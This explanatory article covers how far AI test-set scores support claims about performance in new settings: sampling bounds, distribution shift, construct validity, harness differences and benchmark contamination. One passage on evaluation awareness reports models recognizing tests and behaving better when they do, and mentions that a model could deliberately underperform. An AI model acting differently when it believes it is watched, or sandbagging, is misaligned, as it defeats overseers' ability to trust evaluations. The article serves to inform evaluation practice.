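# Test-set scores as evidence that an AI model will hold up in a new setting

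## What a test-set score measures

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a spam filter, an engineer collects emails that people have labeled "spam" or "not spam" and runs a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match most of the labels. The engineer then needs to know how often the model will be right about emails that nobody has labeled. The standard method is to keep some of the labeled emails out of the fitting procedure and run the finished model on them. The share of these emails that the model classifies correctly is its test-set score.

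An engineer fits a model to the examples in the *training set* and holds back others as the *test set*. A *benchmark* is a public test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets rival developers compare models on the same items. MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, has been a benchmark for language models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the arrangement "one simple trick": developers can do anything they like with the training set, and they compete for rank on the test set.

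Many models are used in a different setting from the one their data came from. A hospital might buy a classifier trained on another country's X-rays, or a firm might process its paperwork with a language model that did well on exam questions. The *source domain* is the setting that supplied the training and test data, and the *target domain* is the setting where the model is used. A *domain shift* (often called a *distribution shift*) is any difference between the two domains in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Extrapolation* is inferring how a model will do in the target domain from evidence gathered elsewhere. Whether a test score supports that inference depends on what the score estimates.

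### Why the split is random

A model's score on its own training examples is nearly worthless as evidence of how it will perform on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a program that stores every training example and looks up the answer would get a perfect score but might do no better than guessing on new examples. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe the more common form of the problem, in which people use the same data to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy, and tend to get an estimate that is too high.

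Holding examples back removes that bias, and choosing them at random makes them representative. Suppose the engineer shuffles 50,000 labelled emails and sets 10,000 aside. Because the split is random, the 10,000 resemble the rest, and they also resemble any further emails that the same mailboxes would yield under the same conditions. Statisticians describe such data with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input and its correct answer. Each test item is one draw from that distribution. The model's true source accuracy is the probability that it answers a new draw correctly. The test score is the fraction of test items it answers correctly. This is an unbiased estimate of the true source accuracy, meaning that if the engineer repeated the test many times with new items, the errors in the estimate would average out to zero.

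An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off a single test is likely to be. For *n* independent items and a margin *t*,

probability that |score − true accuracy| ≥ *t* is at most 2 · exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 items, that is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so there is at least a 95% chance that the score will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true source accuracy. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 items and 9.6 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any model and any data distribution, so its margin can be wider than necessary. For a model whose true accuracy is 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points with 10,000 items.

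The guarantee requires the test items to be independent, and 10,000 X-rays from 2,000 patients are not 10,000 independent items. The developer must also have settled on the model without any contact with the test set. If someone scores 20 models on one test set, each with a 5% chance of a misleading result, the chance that at least one result is misleading can be as high as 100%, so there is no guarantee for the group as a whole. Widening the margin to 1.8 points restores the guarantee if the developer fixed all 20 models in advance. It doesn't if the developer designed the second model after seeing the first one's score, because information has leaked from the test set into the design. Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set is good for only one use. Dive into Deep Learning is less strict, and suggests that the most pessimistic theoretical results on reuse may be too conservative.

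With language models, it is less clear what counts as "more of the same kind", because people write the questions in a typical benchmark rather than drawing them at random from a well-defined pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives results on a science benchmark called GPQA-Diamond in which some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who cares about questions outside the benchmark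 needs generalized accuracy, though it still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

### Where the guarantee ends

Hoeffding's argument concerns draws from one distribution, so it does not bound a model's accuracy on another. A larger test set only makes the estimate of accuracy on the source distribution more precise.

Any claim about how a model will perform in a target domain must rest on some assumption about how that domain relates to the source domain. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, shows this with an extreme case in which a classifier tells cats from dogs. The pictures in the target domain are exactly the same, but every label has flipped, so that what people used to call a cat they now call a dog. A classifier with 95% accuracy in the source domain has 5% accuracy in the target domain, and neither the source data nor the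 new pictures give any sign of the change.

In a more realistic example from the same chapter, a startup wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, including on a randomly split test set, because that set would have held the same mixture of sick older men and healthy students. Age, diet and hormone levels would have worked as shortcuts, meaning features that predict the answer in the source domain but not reliably elsewhere. A random split makes the test set resemble the collected data, even if those data are unrepresentative.

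A shift can also lower accuracy with no change in how the model treats any single case. Suppose a model is right on 98% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 10% of the source data, the expected score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

In a target domain where half the cases are rare, the same model scores

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%.

With 10,000 test items, the Hoeffding margin around 94.2% is 1.4 points, and 79% is far outside it. Each score is correct for its own mixture of cases. An evaluator who had recorded scores for the two groups separately could have predicted the drop by knowing the new mixture and assuming that nothing changed within each group. That prediction would be less precise than the overall score, because only about 1,000 of the 10,000 items are rare cases, which gives the 60% score on them a margin of 4.3 points.

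### Kinds of shift

A distribution over pairs of inputs and answers can change in more than one way. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In Dive into Deep Learning's example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. Under *label shift*, outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still produces the same mix of inputs. For a model that infers illnesses from symptoms, this happens over the course of a year, because influenza causes the same fever in July as in January but far fewer people have it in July. Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the same order can mean different drinks in different places.

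In the example of common and rare cases, the rise in rare cases from 10% to 50% is a covariate shift if they are photographs taken at night, and a label shift if they are patients with the disease. The new overall score is calculated the same way for both. Concept shift is worse, because the 98% and 60% scores would themselves change, and knowing the new mixture would not be enough to work out the new scores. It is also the hardest to notice. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes, in setting out its assumptions, that inputs from the target domain alone cannot show how far the relation between inputs and answers has moved, so someone has to obtain the correct answers.

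### How far accuracy can move

The difference between two domains limits how much a model's error rate can rise from one to the other. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A model getting a case wrong is one such event, so its probability can differ between source and target by at most that distance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on classifying people who adapt their behaviour to the classifier, states the general version of this limit as a lemma. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a similar early theorem, which it presents as the first to connect a model's performance in two domains. Under that theorem, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between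 the inputs, and a distance between the rules that assign the labels.

At a distance of 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy in the source domain may have an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 100% in the target domain. For data that do not overlap, the range is 0 to 100%. Photographs and cartoons do not overlap, and a good classifier might classify both accurately, but the bound is no reason to expect that. The distance must also cover inputs and answers together. In the flipped-label case, the distance is 0 for the pictures alone but 1 for the pictures paired with their labels.

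The distance is also hard to measure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, by fixing a list of task categories in advance and comparing how often each category appears in evaluation and in use. Suppose an evaluation of a coding agent consists of 50% bug fixes, 30% new features and 20% documentation, while the firm's actual work splits 20%, 40% and 40%. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.3. This method misses differences within a category, so if the firm's bugs are harder than the benchmark's, the true distance is larger.

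Even an exact distance is a poor forecast, since it leaves out whether the shift moves cases towards the model's mistakes or away from them. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, a paper on models for tabular data, make this precise. Let *r* be the number of times more common a case is in the target than in the source. As long as every target case could also occur in the source,

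fall in accuracy = source average of (*r* − 1) × *e*,

where *e* is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Only the mistakes enter the sum. In the example above, rare cases become five times as common, and the model's mistakes on them make up 4% of the source data, so they contribute 4 × 4% = 16 points. Common cases shrink to five ninths of their former share, and the mistakes on them, 1.8% of the source data, take back 0.8 points. The total is 15.2 points, which is the fall from 94.2% to 79%. The total variation distance in that example is 0.4, so the worst-case bound would have allowed a fall of 40 points. Had the mixture moved the other way, towards common cases, accuracy would have gone up. Nguyen and colleagues found both kinds of shift in their experiments, with data on adult incomes and on diabetes readmissions among the harmless ones.

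### A harder target or a weaker model

A model's score may fall in a new setting for at least two reasons. The model may have learned something that does not carry over, or the new cases may be harder, so that even a model trained on them would do poorly. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these explanations with two measures. The *source drop* is the model's score in the domain it was trained in (the source) minus its score in the new domain (the target). The *target drop* is the score of the same kind of model trained and tested in the target domain, minus the original model's score there. The source drop minus the target drop is the gap in difficulty between the domains, as measured by the scores of models trained and tested in the same domain.

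Their thought experiment uses three domains, in which home-trained models score 90 (A), 80 (B) and 70 (C).

| Move | Score at home | Score after the move | Score of a model trained in the target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The score falls from 90 to 75 in both of the first two moves, so the fall alone can't show which is worse. The model that moves to C does better there than C's own model, so its developers have little to repair. The problem in the third row is easier to miss because the score rises by 15 points, even though a locally trained model would have done better still.

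Calderon and colleagues then measured more than 14,000 such shifts across seven language tasks and 21 models, including GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so the sizes of the drops are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. A large drop from the source score often reflected a harder target domain. For a given model, the score after a shift also tended to track the score it got in the target domain when trained there, with correlations typically above 0.7. It hardly tracked the score in the source domain. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. With only a handful of domains, a model trained in an easy one has mostly harder ones to move to, which pushes the source correlation below zero. This effect does not explain the high correlation with the target score.

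Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled data from the target domain to train a model there, and an organisation with that much data may have less need of the outside model. A clinic deciding whether 75% accuracy is good enough should look at the 75%, whatever caused it. The target drop becomes relevant when the clinic goes on to consider whether local training would improve on that figure.

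### Level, ranking and robustness

People use a test score to support claims of quite different strength. They may claim that a model will be correct about 94% of the time (its level), that it is better than another model (its ranking), or that it is *robust*, meaning that its performance stays acceptable under a named domain shift. In the source domain, a single test set can establish the level within its margin of error, and also the ranking if the gap between the models is wide enough. In other domains, one of these claims can hold while another fails.

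Model rankings have carried over to new datasets better than accuracy figures have, at least in image recognition. Hardt, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems with the same title as the book, reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny pictures, as on the much bigger ImageNet, and that the ImageNet order holds on many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A related finding, known as accuracy on the line, is that across many models, accuracy on the original dataset and accuracy on the new one often rise together.

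This regularity is empirical, not mathematically guaranteed. In the worst case, the gap between two models can change by twice the total variation distance, since one may lose accuracy while the other gains it. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a proposed learning architecture, proves this bound and notes that more data from the source cannot remove the problem. A lead of 95% over 90% can therefore reverse at a distance of only 0.03, with the first model falling to 92% and the second rising to 93%. Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Language models may also have seen material close to the test during training, so a worse model can score higher because it trained more on such material.

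A single test score supports claims about robustness less than any other claim. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) says it is a common mistake to treat one accuracy figure as a sign that a model will handle differently worded prompts. Princeton University researchers tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and likewise concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They call their findings preliminary, but the findings are consistent with field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks. Models with identical test scores can also respond differently to the same change in conditions, which researchers call underspecification.

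Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model "robust" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies what stays stable, what changes, how far the change may go, and how much loss is tolerable. The tolerance depends on the use. In their example, a model that supports clinical decisions has much less room for error than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A fall from 94.2% to 79% might be a reason to withdraw the clinical model but only a nuisance for the email detector.

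## Stating the claim and listing how the new setting differs

"It scored 94%" describes what happened once, on one set of cases. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs a statement about the future that could turn out to be false. For a hospital considering an X-ray classifier, it might read:

> Version 2.1 of the classifier, run on chest X-rays of adults from our two portable machines and read by the night-shift residents, will leave fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs unreported over the next twelve months.

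The claim includes the model version because suppliers update their models, and a new version may make different mistakes. It includes the machines and patients because the test score may come from different ones, and the residents because they can overrule the classifier or trust it too much. The outcome is an unreported collapsed lung because that is what harms the patient, and a label mismatch on a test set is only a stand-in for it. The hospital should choose the 5% figure before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever rate turned up. The claim has a time limit because patients and equipment change.

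### From the score to the claim

Psychologists have long faced a similar gap between a test result and what people want to conclude from it. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this question to language models. Users care more about whether a model can do the mathematics in their tax return than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark, which is only an indicator of that ability.

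Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the problem in logical form as score + assumptions → claim. The assumptions must be strong enough that the claim has to be true if they and the score are correct. An evaluator first writes the claim, then lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. The evaluator can't list these assumptions if the claim is too vague.

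For a deployment decision, the assumptions form a chain.

| Step in the argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| From the test score to accuracy in the source domain | The test items are independent draws, there are enough of them, and they did not influence the model |
| From the source domain to other datasets for the same task | Performance holds up across datasets and scoring rules |
| From those datasets to the task itself | The datasets cover the task, and the scoring rule reflects success at it |
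| From the task to usefulness in the application | The scoring rule weighs mistakes as the users would, and the task matches what the application requires |

The statistics of test sets cover only the first row. The rows are not strictly cumulative. For example, a hospital that tests a model on its own patients has little need for the second row but still needs the fourth.

The image benchmark ImageNet shows how the third step can go wrong. It has 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. Its best-known scoring rule counts an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matches the label. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's example, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer is scored as correct. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is scored as wrong,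 though all five would be plausible for a dog on a street.

The fourth step can fail even when the benchmark is good. GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, beat an established operational forecasting system on several of the main measures in a benchmark called WeatherBench. Freiesleben and Zezulka rate the benchmark's data and choice of tasks highly. But its default scores penalize errors on storms and other rare, costly events too lightly, and models can score well with blurred forecasts that hedge between possible outcomes. An energy company planning its backup supply would also want to know how uncertain a forecast is, which a score for single-value predictions doesn't measure.

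### Assumptions about the people using it

Some assumptions are about people and can't be checked with any set of test questions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) separates *task assumptions*, which an evaluator can check with samples of real conversations, from *outcome assumptions*, which an evaluator can check only with data on what people do afterwards. The paper illustrates the difference with a randomized trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario.

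Working alone from a complete description written by doctors, the model named the right condition 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. In the trial, where people made the final decision, accuracy was 34%, no better than for participants without a model. Raman and colleagues therefore attribute 12 percentage points of the fall to who wrote the queries, 19 to the back-and-forth, and 30 to outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that people act on what the model tells them.

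The last figure is a remainder, so it also contains any difference between the benchmark and the trial that the first two steps missed. The split between 12 and 19 depends on which assumption the analyst relaxes first. Raman and colleagues say the numbers may not apply to other cases. Still, if the split is roughly right, the best possible set of test conversations would have revealed only about half of the fall.

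A good result on a proxy for the real outcome can mislead in the same way. In another study they discuss, health workers thought notes written with a language model's help were better, and the model led them to rethink their diagnoses, but it did not make them better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

### Listing the differences

Raman and colleagues propose a form, the BenchmarkCard, to make such assumptions explicit. The benchmark's designers state once who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed, whether the exchange is a single message or several, who makes the final decision, and what the score counts. A prospective user then writes beside each answer whether it holds in the new setting. Nobody has yet shown that the form improves decisions, but it takes little effort to fill in. A version for models in general needs a few more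 rows.

| Difference | What to find out about both settings |
|---|---|
| Population | Who is in the data, and what had to happen for them to get there? |
| Instruments | Which scanner, sensor, form or transcription service produced the inputs? |
| Time | When did someone collect the data, and which habits, rules or diseases have changed since? |
| Difficulty | What share of the cases is hard? |
| Users' behavior | Who writes the input, what do they leave out, and what do they do with the output? |
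| Surrounding software | Which model version, instructions, memory, tools and filters are in place? |
| Consequences of error | What does each kind of mistake cost, and who is in a position to catch it? |

The evaluator should mark each row as same, different or unknown. Treating "unknown" as "different" is safest until someone has checked. The evaluator can then rank the rows by how much harm a difference could do and spend the testing budget in that order. A new scanner that changes the brightness of every image probably deserves attention before a small change in the average age of patients. Some rows can be checked in an afternoon with last year's records, while the one on users' behavior may require a trial.

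### Difficulty

Two models with the same score may perform very differently on the cases that matter to a buyer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions along a scale from easy to hard. A model's score is its average success rate over that distribution, so a benchmark with many easy questions mostly measures success on easy questions. Someone whose work is harder would need the average over a distribution with harder questions.

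Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 20% are hard, while a firm's own work is 40% easy and 60% hard.

| | Easy | Hard | Benchmark score | Expected score on the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 45% | 85% | 65% |
| Model B | 90% | 65% | 85% | 75% |

The models tie on the benchmark because A's 5-point lead on the many easy questions cancels B's 20-point lead on the few hard ones. On the firm's work, B is 10 points better.

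Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a gap can move. The limit is how steeply the difference between the models changes with difficulty, multiplied by the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the user's. If easy questions sit at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and hard ones at 0.8, then 40% of the questions have to move by 0.5, an average of 0.2 across all questions. B's advantage rises from −5 to +20 points over that 0.5, or 50 points per unit if it rises evenly. The limit is therefore 50 × 0.2 = 10 points, which equals the change in the example. If one model's lead on the user's mix is larger than the limit, that model must also lead on the benchmark.

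To place real questions on the scale, Sun and colleagues use *item response theory*, which educational testers developed for exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

Fitting a formula to many models' answers gives estimates of each model's ability and each question's difficulty on a shared scale. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of getting the question right. Sun and colleagues made these estimates for 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. In ten of them, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the average question would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale to match the even spread. An even spread is only a neutral default, which they recommend when nobody knows the mix of difficulty in the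 intended use.

They also dropped questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to even out the difficulty. Each benchmark's ranking of models then agreed better, on average, with the rankings from the other seven, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Dropping questions at random had almost no effect (0.895). Much of the gain came from Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. On three of the eight benchmarks, it did not change.

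A firm that knows the right answers to its own cases can put them on the same difficulty scale by running models of known ability on them and fitting only the difficulty. Reweighting also assumes that a model does equally well on any two cases of equal difficulty. An exam question and a messy patient note could be equally hard for different reasons, so the forecast is better for choosing between models than for predicting a model's accuracy. Reweighting also cannot fill in levels of difficulty where a benchmark has no questions. HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, has no questions in one stretch covering about a sixth of the difficulty scale.

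### The system tested and the system used

A language model runs inside other software that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Developers call the version of this software used in testing a *harness*. The harness can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The Decoder reported that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed older material to make room for it.

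The benchmark's organizers now publish results for both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the adapted harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

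Both numbers are correct. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the comparison is fair, while the adapted one lets a model use the features its provider built for it. The most relevant score for a buyer is the one from the setup closest to their own, including smaller settings such as reasoning effort. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the tester selected. In the adapted harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. A firm that selects low effort and discards the model's reasoning between steps is using a system closer to the one that scored 17.5%. On this benchmark, that low-effort run also cost ARC Prize more, at about $38,000 compared with $26,000 at maximum effort.

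The new setting may also differ in how people reach the model. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and for Anthropic's Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the website that voters use. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website, a comparison that directly tests whether the interface made a difference.

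A similar dispute arose in 2024, when experts rated half of the answers in a similar test as inaccurate. According to an article in the Las Vegas Sun, that test also used developer interfaces, and Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not one the public would ask about elections. But public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on Llama 2, so some voters could still use it.

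A test may also differ from real use because the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models have improved a great deal since then.

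A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the model recognized many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, misaligned behavior increased in some of the tests. Test recognition is a bigger problem for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent will respect a restriction, than for claims about skill, because recognizing a test doesn't enable a model to solve a problem beyond its ability, though the model could still do worse on purpose. Tests built from logged real cases are harder to recognize because they lack the tidy scenarios that give a test away.

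### Splitting a known fall into parts

Sometimes a model has already scored worse in the new setting than on the test set, and the organization has to decide how to respond. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. That relation can be compared fairly only on cases that occur in both settings, so the method uses a group of such cases for the comparison.

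Suppose a clinic trains a model on children and adults, and another clinic uses it on adults and people over 75.

| Patients | Share in source | Share in target | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 0% | 98% | – |
| Adults | 50% | 50% | 86% | 80% |
| Over 75 | 0% | 50% | – | 66% |

Accuracy falls 19 points, from 92% in the source to 73% in the target. Both settings include adults aged 75 or under, and accuracy on this shared group splits the fall into three parts. Accuracy in the source drops 6 points (92 to 86) when the children, who were easy cases, are excluded. It drops another 6 (86 to 80) between the source's adults and the target's, although the two groups look the same in the data. It drops the last 7 (80 to 73) when the rest of the target's patients are included, because the model was not trained on anyone over 75.

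Each part needs a different response. For the first 6 points, the developer can retrain on the existing data and give adults more weight. For the second 6, someone has to find out what differs between the two groups of adults, add the missing information, or collect new labelled cases, because more of the old data will not help. For the last 7, the clinic needs labelled cases from patients over 75, and until it has them it could avoid using the model for those patients.

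Real data rarely fall into such neat groups. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which domain a case came from, and give the most weight to the cases where its prediction is least confident. The method needs enough labelled cases from the target domain to score a model, but fewer than it would take to train one.

They tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers had left education out of the data, and it tends to be higher in Maryland. With education added, a new model trained only on West Virginians reached 70% in Maryland. In another experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25, and the method pointed to unfamiliar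 cases as the problem. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The education example also shows that whether a difference counts as a "changed relation" depends on which variables the data record. If the original table had included a column for education, the same difference between the states would have appeared as a change in the inputs. The division between the two input parts is also partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so a manager has little reason to read much into a point or two either way.

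Part of a fall in score may be impossible to fix, because harder cases can lower the score of even the best possible predictor, as a simulation in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) illustrates. In other cases, the cause may be a fault that an engineer can fix in a day. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that inputs can change because the population changes or because the software that prepares the data breaks. Its method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known answers to estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults. It makes sense to check for a broken data feed before paying for new labels.

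### A claim for a triage model

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a language model that reads a nurse's notes on a patient arriving at the emergency department and suggests how urgent the case is. The vendor reports 94% agreement with a panel of doctors on 5,000 past records from a large teaching hospital. The buyer is a smaller hospital, and its written claim might be:

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, version 4.1 of the model will advise our triage nurses on adults who arrive without a referral. It will run inside our own triage form, with its instructions and settings frozen. The nurses will make the final decision. They will place fewer than 2% of the patients who need immediate care in a lower category, and no more than 15% of the other patients in the immediate category. Two senior doctors who have not seen the model's suggestion will judge afterwards who needed immediate care.

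The hospital then lists what would have to be true for the vendor's 94% to support this.

| Assumption | Does it hold? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are similar | No: the teaching hospital receives many referrals | Last year's mix of ages and complaints, with the vendor's score for each group |
| The notes are similar | Unknown | The model's output on a few hundred local notes, judged by doctors |
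| The share of hard cases is similar | Unknown | The doctors' difficulty ratings for samples from both hospitals |
| The vendor tested the same system | No: its test supplied the full record, and the form supplies only the nurse's notes | The vendor's test, rerun through the form |
| Nurses follow good suggestions and reject bad ones | Unknown | A comparison of nurses' decisions with and without the model |
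| All errors matter equally | No: a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm | Separate counts of the two errors |

For now, the 94% supports a much narrower claim, that the model alone usually agrees with doctors about complete records from a teaching hospital. The vendor could strengthen its evidence within weeks by rerunning its test through the form and counting the two kinds of error separately, but only the hospital can find out what its nurses do with the suggestions.

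The hospital can also use the written claim to work out how much evidence it needs. To be 95% confident that the nurses miss fewer than 2% of urgent patients, it must observe 149 such patients without a miss, because if the true miss rate were 2%, that would happen less than 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). If the nurses miss one, it needs 236 urgent patients in total. If 5% of arrivals are urgent, it will take about 3,000 arrivals to observe 149 urgent patients, and a department that sees fewer than that in six months will have to extend the period or pool its results with another hospital's.

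## Checking what a high score can hide

Before a hospital spends six months counting urgent patients, it can examine the vendor's 94% score. The model may have scored that high because test items leaked into its training data, or because it relies on a shortcut that works only in the source domain. Even a sound score may be a poor guide if the same training procedure could have produced many other models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. An evaluator can check for these problems before the hospital uses the model on live patients, although some of the checks need the vendor's cooperation.

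### Leaked items and tuning to the test

The margin of error around a test score is valid only if the test items had no influence on the model. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Language models are especially prone to it because developers train them on much of the public internet, where most benchmarks are also posted. *Leakage between splits* is an older problem, in which the same case, or a near copy of it, ends up in both the training set and the test set. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers, Liao, Taori and colleagues report that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms. With medical images, the near copies are usually other pictures of the same patient, so developers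 should keep all of a patient's images in the same set.

Repeated use can also make a test set less reliable, even without any copying. Suppose a developer scores 100 models on the same 1,000 items, and all of them have a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and if the models' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 83%. A developer who selects that model and reports its score overstates its accuracy by about 3 points.

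In practice, reusing a test set has inflated scores surprisingly little. Liao and colleagues report that years of reuse led to little or no overfitting (fitting the quirks of the particular test items) on ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform. A likely reason is that models built for the same task make many of the same mistakes, so luck has less effect on which one scores highest. Most of that evidence concerns classifiers and predates current language models. A developer can avoid the problem by setting aside a second test set and scoring only the final model on it.

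Contamination has done more damage, and the clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI coding. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the project's fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

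OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that was missing from the task description, such as a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs that were not part of the task. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score on the full benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best models already scored 80.9%.

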